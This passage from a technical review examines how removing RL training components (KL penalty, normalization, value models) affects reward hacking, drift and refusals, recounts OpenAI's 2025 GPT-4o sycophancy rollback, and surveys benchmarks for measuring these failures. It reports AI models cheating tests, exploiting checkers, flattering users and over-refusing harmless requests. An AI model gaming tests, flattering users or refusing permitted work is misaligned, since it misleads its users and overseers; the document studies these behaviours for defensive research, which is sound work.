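| Quality × different wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. The exception is the Arena-Hard score in the last row, where the arms are within a point of each other even though the arm without the division gave far more varied answers. Someone who compared only those two win rates would have missed the difference in variety. With the quality-only reward, removing the division did little for variety. Training cut the number of distinct answers from the starting model's 5.28 to just over 2 in both arms.

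The KL penalty complicates this comparison. Dividing rewards by a standard deviation σ rescales them relative to the penalty, so a coefficient of β acts like βσ. If σ is 0.1, removing the division makes the penalty effectively ten times stronger. Li and colleagues' objective includes a KL term, so some of the improvement could come from this change in the penalty's strength. GARDO's arms with β = 0 avoid this problem.

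### Equal training reward, better validation

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) found that no longer normalizing advantages across the whole batch left training reward about the same but improved accuracy on AIME 2025, a maths competition outside the training data. Their method uses a value model, and such methods usually include this normalization. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve, and expected a sound method to reach nearly full marks on them.

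Their explanation is that updates should fade as the policy approaches a perfect score, because little remains to learn. Normalization scales the remaining advantages back up by dividing them by their standard deviation. Suppose a batch has 1,024 answers with the same baseline, and all pass except one that the checker wrongly rejects. That answer's normalized advantage is about −32, so one checking error has a large effect on the update. Normalization also subtracts the batch mean, which can turn a small positive advantage negative. The ablation removed both steps together, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the division.

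On a larger set of about 40,000 problems, removing normalization brought only modest gains. Qi and colleagues suggest this was because training had not yet converged. If so, normalization could look harmless in a short ablation because most of its damage comes after the training reward has levelled off.

### When normalization matters little or helps

Dividing by the standard deviation can do less harm when rewards are pass-or-fail. Li and colleagues found that it had little effect on maths problems with these rewards. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. In a group of up to 16 answers with at least one pass and one failure, the standard deviation is between 0.24 and 0.5, so the division can change the relative weight of two such groups by at most a factor of about two. The much larger effect on rare passes described earlier requires large groups. With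 16 answers and a 1% pass rate, 85% of groups contain no pass and produce no update.

Continuous rewards have no such floor. Wei and colleagues measured the spread of rewards in Pendulum, a simulated task of swinging a pole upright. With 25 actions per attempt, the standard deviation of a group at the 95th percentile grew to 657 times that of a group at the 5th, and the version with the division did worse than the one without it. With five actions, the ratio reached about 300,000, but the division did no harm because the task was so easy that even the smallest batch was enough.

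Li and colleagues argue that normalization is safe for maths because the reward is free of noise. But a noise-free reward can still be wrong, as when a program cheats its tests and passes every time. If one of 16 programs cheats and the honest ones all fail, dividing by the standard deviation raises the cheat's advantage from +0.94 to +3.9. This supports the earlier suggestion that normalization could amplify rare hacks, but none of these experiments tested it by counting hacks.

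*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 base models on 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard maths problems. On the easy set, rewards soon became nearly identical. Dividing by their small standard deviation destabilized training, and removing the division helped. On the hard set, rewards stayed varied, and removing the division made little difference.

The same researchers got better results than with GRPO's normalization by subtracting each group's own mean but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In the example at the start of this section, this would give the first group advantages of ±1.72 and the second ±0.17, preserving the tenfold difference between them. Liu and colleagues credit the improvement to smaller gradients, but the preserved difference may matter more because, as Wei and colleagues note, popular optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore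 the overall size of the gradient.

*Tricks or Traps?* also repeats an argument that normalizing within a single prompt encourages reward hacking, but it evaluated the normalization methods by accuracy on maths benchmarks and did not measure hacking. Together, these results suggest that the division is riskiest when rewards are graded, noisy and close together, as many rewards from language-model judges are. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, switched the division off when training on 13,000 writing, instruction and decision-support prompts with rewards partly from such a judge.

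### What a value model changes

A value model predicts the final reward from the text so far, so it can give each token its own advantage. Suppose a coding model passes a problem 30% of the time. In one response, it plans normally, writes a line that ends the tests early, and writes the rest of the program. The response passes and earns a reward of 1.

One value model has already learned that the cheating line guarantees a pass, so its prediction rises from 0.3 to 1 after that line. Another has not learned this, and its prediction falls to 0.05 because the program looks broken. The table compares the advantages when each step's advantage depends only on the change in prediction (λ = 0) with those obtained by subtracting a group average of 0.3.

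| Part of the response | Value model that knows the cheat | Value model that does not | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal planning | 0 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Line that ends the tests | +0.7 | −0.25 | +0.7 |
| Rest of the program | 0 | +0.95 | +0.7 |

A value model that has learned to predict when the cheat will pass assigns credit for the pass to the line that caused it, which could help the policy learn the cheat in fewer samples. It also avoids reinforcing unrelated planning, which could reduce drift. With the group average as the baseline, training reinforces planning tokens when a response passes and penalizes them when it fails, and these effects cancel over many samples. An exact value model therefore makes training less noisy without changing what it favours on average, and the reduced noise could speed up both hacking and honest learning.

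An inaccurate value model can change the average direction of training. In the example, it discourages the cheating line only until it learns that the cheat works. Errors could also encourage hacking. According to *GRPO-λ* (2025), developers often initialize the value model from a reward model. If that reward model scores confident language too highly, for example, the value model may reinforce a confident phrase before the final reward arrives.

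The setting λ controls how much these errors matter. When λ is below 1, the value model's predictions partly replace observed rewards, which is called bootstrapping. At λ = 1 there is no bootstrapping, and the cheating line gets +0.7 with either value model. At λ = 0.99, the final step has only 0.004% of its full weight in the advantage of a token 1,000 steps earlier. In a long response, the advantage of an early decision to cheat would then depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions.

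Qi and colleagues show that such errors can disrupt training. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 made a stable run unstable. Their value model predicted rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1, and training became stable when they restricted its predictions to that range. A common check on the value model was also misleading. The model appeared to predict its training targets almost perfectly, but those targets contained its own earlier predictions. Comparing its predictions with the observed rewards gave a more realistic measure of its accuracy.

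Some newer methods also give the value model information that the policy doesn't receive, such as the correct answer or the grading tests. This could help the value model detect exploits earlier and cause training to reinforce them more precisely, but it could also help the value model detect sound solutions. No choice of baseline fixes a faulty reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that policies may exploit an incomplete reward under both PPO and GRPO.

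### Comparisons with and without a value model

de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, compared PPO with GRPO and other methods without a value model on five classical control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated humanoid walk. They ran each version with ten random seeds and measured the total reward per attempt. PPO with its value model did much better on every task except CartPole, the pole-balancing task. There it often reached the maximum score and then declined rapidly.

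The comparison changed more than the value model. Standard PPO discounted later rewards and updated after 128 steps, while the other methods used undiscounted rewards from whole attempts. The groups also combined attempts from separate simulations, rather than several answers to the same prompt as in language models.

Wei and colleagues' study is larger and better controlled, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They compared the methods at equal batch sizes with the same policy objective and no KL penalty. They used two control tasks, and also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths and a 4-billion-parameter agent that completes tasks by typing computer commands. The table shows average benchmark scores for three levels of bootstrapping.

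| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, moderate | PPO, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Maths, 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Computer agent, 128 | 29.1% | not tested | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Computer agent, 2,048 | 38.9% | not tested | 39.1% | 38.5% |

The value model helped when batches were small, but GRPO caught up as they grew. This may help explain GRPO's weak results in the 2025 study, which used groups of only eight attempts. At small scale, the agent with the value model also matched GRPO's result using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch size, however, GRPO reached the same scores with 18–29% less computation.

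Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely an estimated update points in the direction that would raise expected reward fastest. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine of the angle between them is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c measures how well the method's average update is aligned with the ideal direction, and ν measures its noise. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. At B = 100, PPO scores 0.57 and GRPO 0.30, but at B = 10,000, PPO scores 0.80 and GRPO 0.95. Larger batches reduce noise but not the bias from the value model's errors. Measurements in the control tasks closely fitted the formula.

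The "ideal direction" in this analysis raises the training reward, even if that reward is flawed. An update closer to this direction might therefore lead to more reward hacking. The study measured task scores, compute use and gradient direction. Neither it nor the 2025 study measured hacking, refusals or drift from the starting model.

### The missing safety experiment

A limited literature search found no study that removes the value model and reports refusals, reward hacking or drift. Such a study may exist, but the available evidence does not show whether removing the value model makes a policy less safe.

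A useful experiment would train a policy on coding problems with tests that a program can cheat, use a separate checker to identify the cheats, and include at least four arms.

| Arm | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Group average, no value model | Baseline for comparison |
| Value model without bootstrapping (λ = 1) | Effect of a less noisy baseline |
| Value model with light bootstrapping | Effect of limited reliance on its predictions |
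| Value model with heavy bootstrapping | Effect of strong reliance on its predictions |

All arms should use the same starting policy, prompts, clipping, KL setting and number of responses per prompt, and leave advantages unnormalized. In Wei and colleagues' language-model runs, GRPO usually sampled 16 responses per prompt and normalized advantages within each group, while PPO sampled one and normalized across the batch. Any of these choices could cause a difference in hacking between those runs.

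Repeating the experiment at several batch sizes would help separate noise from bias. In theory, the first two arms have the same average gradient up to a constant factor, so a difference caused by noise should shrink as batches grow. A difference caused by the value model's errors should persist in the arms with bootstrapping.

Researchers would count confirmed cheats at equal pass rates, test whether the model refuses harmful requests, and measure KL divergence from the starting policy on unrelated prompts. They should also record the value model's prediction just before and after each cheating line. A jump would show that the value model had learned to predict that the cheat would pass.

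Wei and colleagues' existing models could allow a first test that needs no new training. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO and PPO with moderate bootstrapping reached nearly identical scores on both language-model tasks. If the researchers kept those models, they could compare refusals and drift, although other differences between the runs would make the cause of any gap uncertain.

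## The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged them when they needed to hear disagreement. OpenAI believes that several training changes together weakened a reward signal that had limited this sycophancy. Its review missed the problem because the tests mostly measured ability and user approval, and none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy.

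### The training changes

OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is the fullest account of the update. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for launch. The reinforcement learning stage uses several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers.

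The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user between conversations) and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI does not identify the primary signal, the weight of any signal or the optimizer in its post-mortem.

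A simplified example shows how changes that look harmless separately could have this effect. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a candid or a flattering answer before training, and the combined reward favours the candid one by 0.20. Three training changes each reduce that lead by 0.08. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the formula for the penalized optimum gives these shares.

| Changes included | Candid answer's lead in reward | Flattering answers |
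|---|---|---|
| None | +0.20 | 1.8% |
| Any one | +0.12 | 8.3% |
| Any two | +0.04 | 31% |
| All three | −0.04 | 69% |

Each change alone adds 6.5 percentage points, so adding the three results would predict about 21% for the combined model instead of 69%. But testing the changes separately would still have given some warning if anyone had counted flattering answers. If the tests measured only user approval, and users liked the flattery, every change would have looked like an improvement.

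A reward signal can also lose influence even if its weight stays the same. If the trainer divides advantages by their standard deviation, adding a second, uncorrelated signal with the same spread reduces the first signal's contribution to 71% of what it was. Whether OpenAI's training worked this way is unknown.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then over-optimized against it. Such a model would learn from ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between answers. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks the thumbs-up button, and quotes John Schulman, who led the PPO paper and thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Users who click the thumbs buttons are always rating answers to their own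 prompts.

### What the review measured

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful. Staff called the eventual winner HH.

| Test | What it measured | Result for HH |
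|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test on a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
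| Hands-on expert testing | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both used thumbs ratings. If training on those ratings worked, they should have improved whether the answers had become more useful or only more flattering. The preference-trained image models had a similar problem because some of the metrics used to check them resembled the training reward.

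The safety evaluations concentrated on attempts to misuse the model, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who asks for advice in good faith. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and the tendency to mirror users, but had not made that work part of its launch process. Its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

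Accounts of the expert testing differ. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. In both accounts, the warning came from people who had talked to the model, and OpenAI released the model anyway because the A/B results were good. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

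### Release and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that another user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI listed validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the update's faults.

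Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The restored version, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

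### How far the explanation can be trusted

The incident is a clear production failure in which good scores accompanied a harmful change in behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the optimizer components discussed so far, because OpenAI diluted a reward signal and did not report removing a KL penalty, clipping, normalization or a value model. It is still comparable because the primary reward signal seems to have had a protective effect that the main launch tests did not measure.

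Even that effect is an inference. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and has published no controlled ablation, such as a run without the thumbs signal or one with the primary signal's influence restored. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributes the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback and does not mention a weakened primary signal. It also describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of training, so the April signal may have extended an existing practice.

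If the new thumbs signal first appeared in HH, it may have made the sycophancy worse, but it cannot explain why GG was already sycophantic. Other parts of the release could also have contributed. According to Lambert, the system prompt changed along with the model, and OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The harm from this one update is also hard to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. The cases span several months and more than one version of the model, but HH was in general use for only a few days.

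### Controlled tests of the suspected causes

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) provides controlled evidence on similar causes in other models. Its main measure, inappropriate agreement, counts answers that fail to challenge a claim that needs correction. An AI grader judges the answers, and it matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples.

They first examined human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers to their own prompts, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%. The gap widened from 8.6 to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. On the same kind of claim, annotators recruited across five countries for another dataset slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. OpenAI's suspicion about user feedback is therefore plausible,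 but the effect depends on who gives the feedback and how. The researchers did not train a model on these preferences, so they did not test whether doing so would make it more agreeable.

They did test a change in the reward, using GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a language-model judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, one run used a grading rubric that emphasized the value and another used one that favoured its opposite. The instructions for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, yet the supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that validated the user's views.

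| Training step | Extra inappropriate agreement when the rubric emphasized the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

By the end of training, emphasizing any of the 20 values in the rubric produced more inappropriate agreement than a neutral judge did, so rewarding a desirable quality can increase sycophancy as a side effect. The effect was small, with 39.9% inappropriate agreement under the emphasized rubrics and 37.9% under the neutral judge. The values were also selected as likely to cause the problem, and among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The gap for the selected values was still growing at the last step, so a short ablation would have underestimated it.

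Personal information had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures do not estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. But they make memory a more credible contributor to the April failure than OpenAI's post-mortem suggests, and they imply that an offline test without user profiles could miss part of the problem.

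### Sycophancy testing since the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It said it would block launches over problems such as deception or personality, even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence was qualitative. It also committed to giving hands-on testing more weight, letting volunteers try some models early, and announcing even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI had also said in its first statement that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

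OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) shows that the company had begun measuring sycophancy and training against it. Graders scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy, and OpenAI used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

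This is the most direct evidence that OpenAI reduced the problem, but the card does not say whether the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test scores. If the same grader supplied both, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery the grader detects. Real traffic is a better test than a fixed set of prompts because the conversations are new, but it does not remove this concern.

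*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that some users complained GPT-5 had lost the rapport they had with GPT-4o, and that OpenAI restored the older model for paying users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. User approval can thus still favour a more sycophantic model, so sycophancy needs to be measured separately.

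Later system cards cover related behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card includes scores for mental health and emotional reliance. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers these areas and self-harm, using simulated users who respond to the model over long conversations, and also describes safety checks during online experiments. But it gives no sycophancy score, and emotional reliance is a different problem, because a model can praise a bad business plan without encouraging dependence. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but the card does not allow a comparison with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol in similar simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

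OpenAI has also developed a way to test a complete candidate model before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last answer and generating a new one with the candidate. Because the candidate contains all the training changes, this can reveal combined effects that tests of individual changes miss.

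*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares its method's forecasts with what happened after release. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, and one rate was 21 times higher than predicted. The main study covered only reasoning models, whereas the April failure involved a faster chat model. The method generates only one new answer per conversation, so it may miss flattery that builds up over several turns.

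On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes another check that searches past conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened, then asks AI judges whether the model did something wrong. The company says it does not use mood as a training target, which avoids repeating the problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the search is poorly suited to finding sycophancy that pleases the user, because the user's mood may improve.

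## Measurements that would reveal a lost safety role

In most of the cases below, the usual score was similar for the two arms or better for the one without the component, but the arms differed on another measure.

| Component and setting | Score that looked equal or better | Measure that showed a difference | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, image composition | GenEval: 0.95 without, 0.95 with | DeQA: 2.77 without, 4.01 with | Harmful |
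| KL penalty, preference-trained images | PickScore: 23.41 without, 23.31 with | Comparison of pictures from different seeds | Harmful |
| KL penalty, ImageNet categories | Inception Score: 221 without, 212 with | Recall: 0.32 without, 0.40 with | Harmful |
| KL penalty, code with cheatable tests | Passing the tests, which both arms learned to do | Reasoning compared with code; misalignment evaluations | Mixed: more open cheating, more misalignment |
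| KL penalty, chat models trained on one task | Similar target accuracy | None: average accuracy on other tasks was mostly similar too | None clear |
| Working clipping, text in images | Text score: 0.94 without, 0.93 with | Gold score: 0.88 without, 0.99 with | Harmful |
| Upper clipping limit, maths | Similar average accuracy | Solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts | Helpful |
| Clipping, maths with Llama | Accuracy up 11 points by step 100 | Accuracy after step 150 | Harmful |
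| Division by standard deviation, text in images | Text score: 0.92 without, 0.93 with | Diversity: 19.4 without, 18.2 with | Helpful |
| Division by standard deviation, chat | Arena-Hard: 68.8% without, 69.7% with | Distinct answers: 5.49 without, 3.35 with | Helpful |
| Batch normalization, maths | Similar training reward | Accuracy on a new competition | Helpful |
| Value model, maths and computer agent | Similar scores at large batch sizes | Nobody measured safety | Unknown |
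| GPT-4o's primary reward signal (weakened) | User preference in A/B tests | Hands-on testing, then user complaints | Harmful, by OpenAI's account |

Removing normalization helped in all three rows, so a hidden effect is not by itself a reason to keep a component. The usual score can also overstate a component's benefit, as the proxy score did for the KL penalty in the 2022 GPT-3 experiment.

None of these rows gives a separate result for refusals of harmful requests. To detect a lost safety role, a test suite has to cover refusals as well as reward hacking, drift and wider behaviour.

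### Reward hacking

Tests the policy has never seen should distinguish a program that solves a coding problem from one that stores the visible answers. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked how well this works in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems, with editable copies of the visible tests and the script that runs them. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also flagged edits to the test files, had language models judge the final code, and reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

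Hidden tests were a crude way to detect hacks. On 145 problems with clear specifications, Claude Code wrote six programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two were honest attempts, three used heuristics such as a fixed answer for large inputs, and only one was a hack. Three other programs that used heuristics passed every test. Most of the programs with hard-coded answers failed even the visible tests, so an ablation limited to rewarded programs would miss them. Edit detection also flagged correct solutions, because Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the testing script after solving the problem.

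The language-model judges did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known hack, though there were just 12 confirmed cases and the researchers only spot-checked the unflagged programs.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without a judge by making honest success impossible. It alters tests to contradict the written specification, for example by expecting 3 where the right answer is 2, and tells models to follow the specification, so any pass is a cheat. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on real software repairs but only 2.9% of those based on competition problems.

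When each competition problem had two contradictory tests, a stricter prompt that told GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed tests cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. An ablation that used only the strict prompt might therefore show almost no cheating in either arm. A low rate in a small model may also mean only that its attempts to cheat failed the tests.

In *ImpossibleBench*, language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats on competition problems but only 42–65% of those on software repairs, so the strong results for judges in *EvilGenie* may not carry over to larger programs.

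The tasks in the djinn dataset have honest solutions. According to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, the dataset has about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checker, plus one secure checker. The difference between the rewards from the flawed and secure checkers estimates the amount of hacking. Suppose 60 of 100 programs pass the flawed checker and 45 of those also pass the secure one. The gap is 15 points, but if six of those 15 programs are honest attempts with bugs that the flawed checker missed, only nine are hacks. Someone still has to read the programs in the gap to tell the hacks from the honest attempts.

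The choice of model also matters, because an ablation cannot show whether a component restrains hacking if the model does not hack with or without it. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on another 13. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35%. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%. Qwen models also learned to hack very slowly in reinforcement learning.

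Newer benchmarks extend these checks beyond short programs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds detectable exploits into other tasks, including text games. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places a solution or the hidden tests where an agent can find them, and records whether it uses them. Detection is automatic, but the benchmark counts an agent that cheats in any other way as honest. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tool-use tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. An ablation should therefore include problems the policy rarely solves honestly.

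For writing or images, no program can check the answer, so researchers need a gold reward that stays outside training and does not closely resemble the training reward. A cheaper warning sign comes from *GARDO*, which uses it to decide which images to penalize:

U = w(R) − average of w(R₁), …, w(R_K)

Here w is the share of the other outputs in its batch that an output outscores, R is the training reward, and R₁ to R_K are other scorers. If an image beats 95% of its batch on the training reward but only 40% and 50% on two other scorers, U is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50. Researchers could log U in both arms without using it in training. U would not detect a hack that also gets high scores from the other scorers.

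### Distribution drift

Each measure of drift misses something important.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL on training prompts | Distance moved on the task | Changes elsewhere |
| KL on unrelated prompts | Side effects of training | Whether a change is harmful |
| Entropy | Collapse onto a few outputs, or growing randomness | What the outputs contain |
| Diversity | Repeated content across answers to one prompt | Quality, since nonsense can be diverse |
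| Legibility | Reasoning that people can no longer follow | Readable reasoning that does not match the action |
| General capability | Lost skills | Lost refusals or honesty |

The KL divergence should be reported separately for each kind of prompt. Suppose the reference declines 99% of harmful requests and the trained policy declines only 50%. Counting only whether the model declines or complies, the divergence on those requests is

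0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) = 1.6

If harmful requests make up 1% of a mixed set of prompts and nothing else has changed, the average divergence over the whole set is 0.016. A harmless change can produce a far larger divergence, such as 13.8 if the policy starts every answer with a phrase that the reference used once in a million answers.

The usual KL penalty averages over the trained policy's outputs, which rarely include a behaviour the policy has lost. Suppose the reference policy says "I don't know" to 10% of questions and the trained policy to 0.01%. The divergence is 0.10 when averaged over the trained policy's outputs but 0.60 when averaged over the reference's. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues note in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) that *RL's Razor* linked forgetting to the divergence averaged over the reference's outputs. This version also suits ablations, because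 researchers can sample the reference once and score the same outputs under every arm.

Entropy and diversity are complementary measures. A policy that alternates between two honest solutions has the same entropy as one that alternates between an honest solution and a hack. A policy can also keep its entropy high by rewording a single idea, and counting distinct answers would detect this.

Researchers could test legibility by giving a person or a weaker model the reasoning without the final answer and asking them to predict the answer. They should report general capability for each task instead of as an average.

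### Refusals

A test of refusals needs harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and questions with no answer. The sizes below come from *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) for the first four sets and from Song and colleagues for the last three.

| Test set | Prompts | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 300 harmful requests | Decline |
| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful requests | Decline |
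| XSTest | 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous | Answer |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 harmless requests that look harmful | Answer |
| SUM | 246 unanswerable maths problems | Say it does not know |
| UMWP | 600 unanswerable word problems | Say it does not know |
| SelfAware | 1,032 unanswerable factual questions | Say it does not know |

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests. López-Ávila and colleagues came close to producing such a model when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.14%, but its refusal rate on the safe requests in XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) describes over-refusal as a common side effect of safety training.

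A single over-refusal benchmark may miss a large increase in refusals. In a Qwen2.5-7B run by Lee and colleagues, refusals rose only from 8.4% to 10.0% on XSTest but from 17.9% to 47.8% on OR-Bench-Hard. Paired prompts give a more precise test. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote 1,539 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. Adding similar pairs to the training data cut wrongful refusals from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. Scoring only one half of each pair would have missed one of these changes.

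HarmBench and XSTest would not reveal the loss of "I don't know" answers after maths training, so the suite also needs unanswerable questions. It needs answerable questions as a control, because a model that always answers "I don't know" would otherwise score perfectly. SUM's problems are altered versions of answerable ones, so the originals can serve as the control. Its human-checked test set is the better choice, because Song and colleagues judged only 87% of a sample of the automatically altered problems to be correctly altered.

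For models that reason before answering, the reasoning and the final answer need separate scores. Kim and Kumar scored both on 1,000 harmful prompts, which distinguishes a model that considers a harmful plan and then declines from one that carries it out.

### Sycophancy, honesty and misalignment

Sycophancy benchmarks measure several different behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) and *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) both use several to cover them.

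| Benchmark | Behaviour it measures |
|---|---|
| SycophancyEval | Abandoning a correct answer after the user asks "Are you sure?" |
| SycEval | Changing a correct answer to a wrong one after a rebuttal |
| Perez opinion prompts | Agreeing with the user's views on philosophy, politics or language research |
| ELEPHANT | Protecting the user's self-image or accepting the user's assumptions |
| SYCON Bench | Sycophancy over a conversation of several turns |

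ELEPHANT comes closest to the failure in GPT-4o, because it includes personal advice and posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. *SyPS* (2026) tested nine open models under several prompt wordings to measure how much the scores depend on wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) identifies two confounds in a sycophancy benchmark, though the models it tested still gave in to rebuttals of every strength. An ablation should therefore use the same prompt wordings in both arms, preferably several.

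Pushback tests count only answers that were right at first, so two arms with different accuracy are scored on different sets of questions. Restricting the comparison to questions both arms answered correctly avoids this.

Impossible tasks are an easy way to test honesty. Zhong and colleagues let models report a faulty task and stop, which cut GPT-5's cheating on software repairs with contradictory tests from 54% to 9%. An ablation could count how often models in each arm report the fault. It should also include solvable tasks, in case models in one arm report faults to avoid work.

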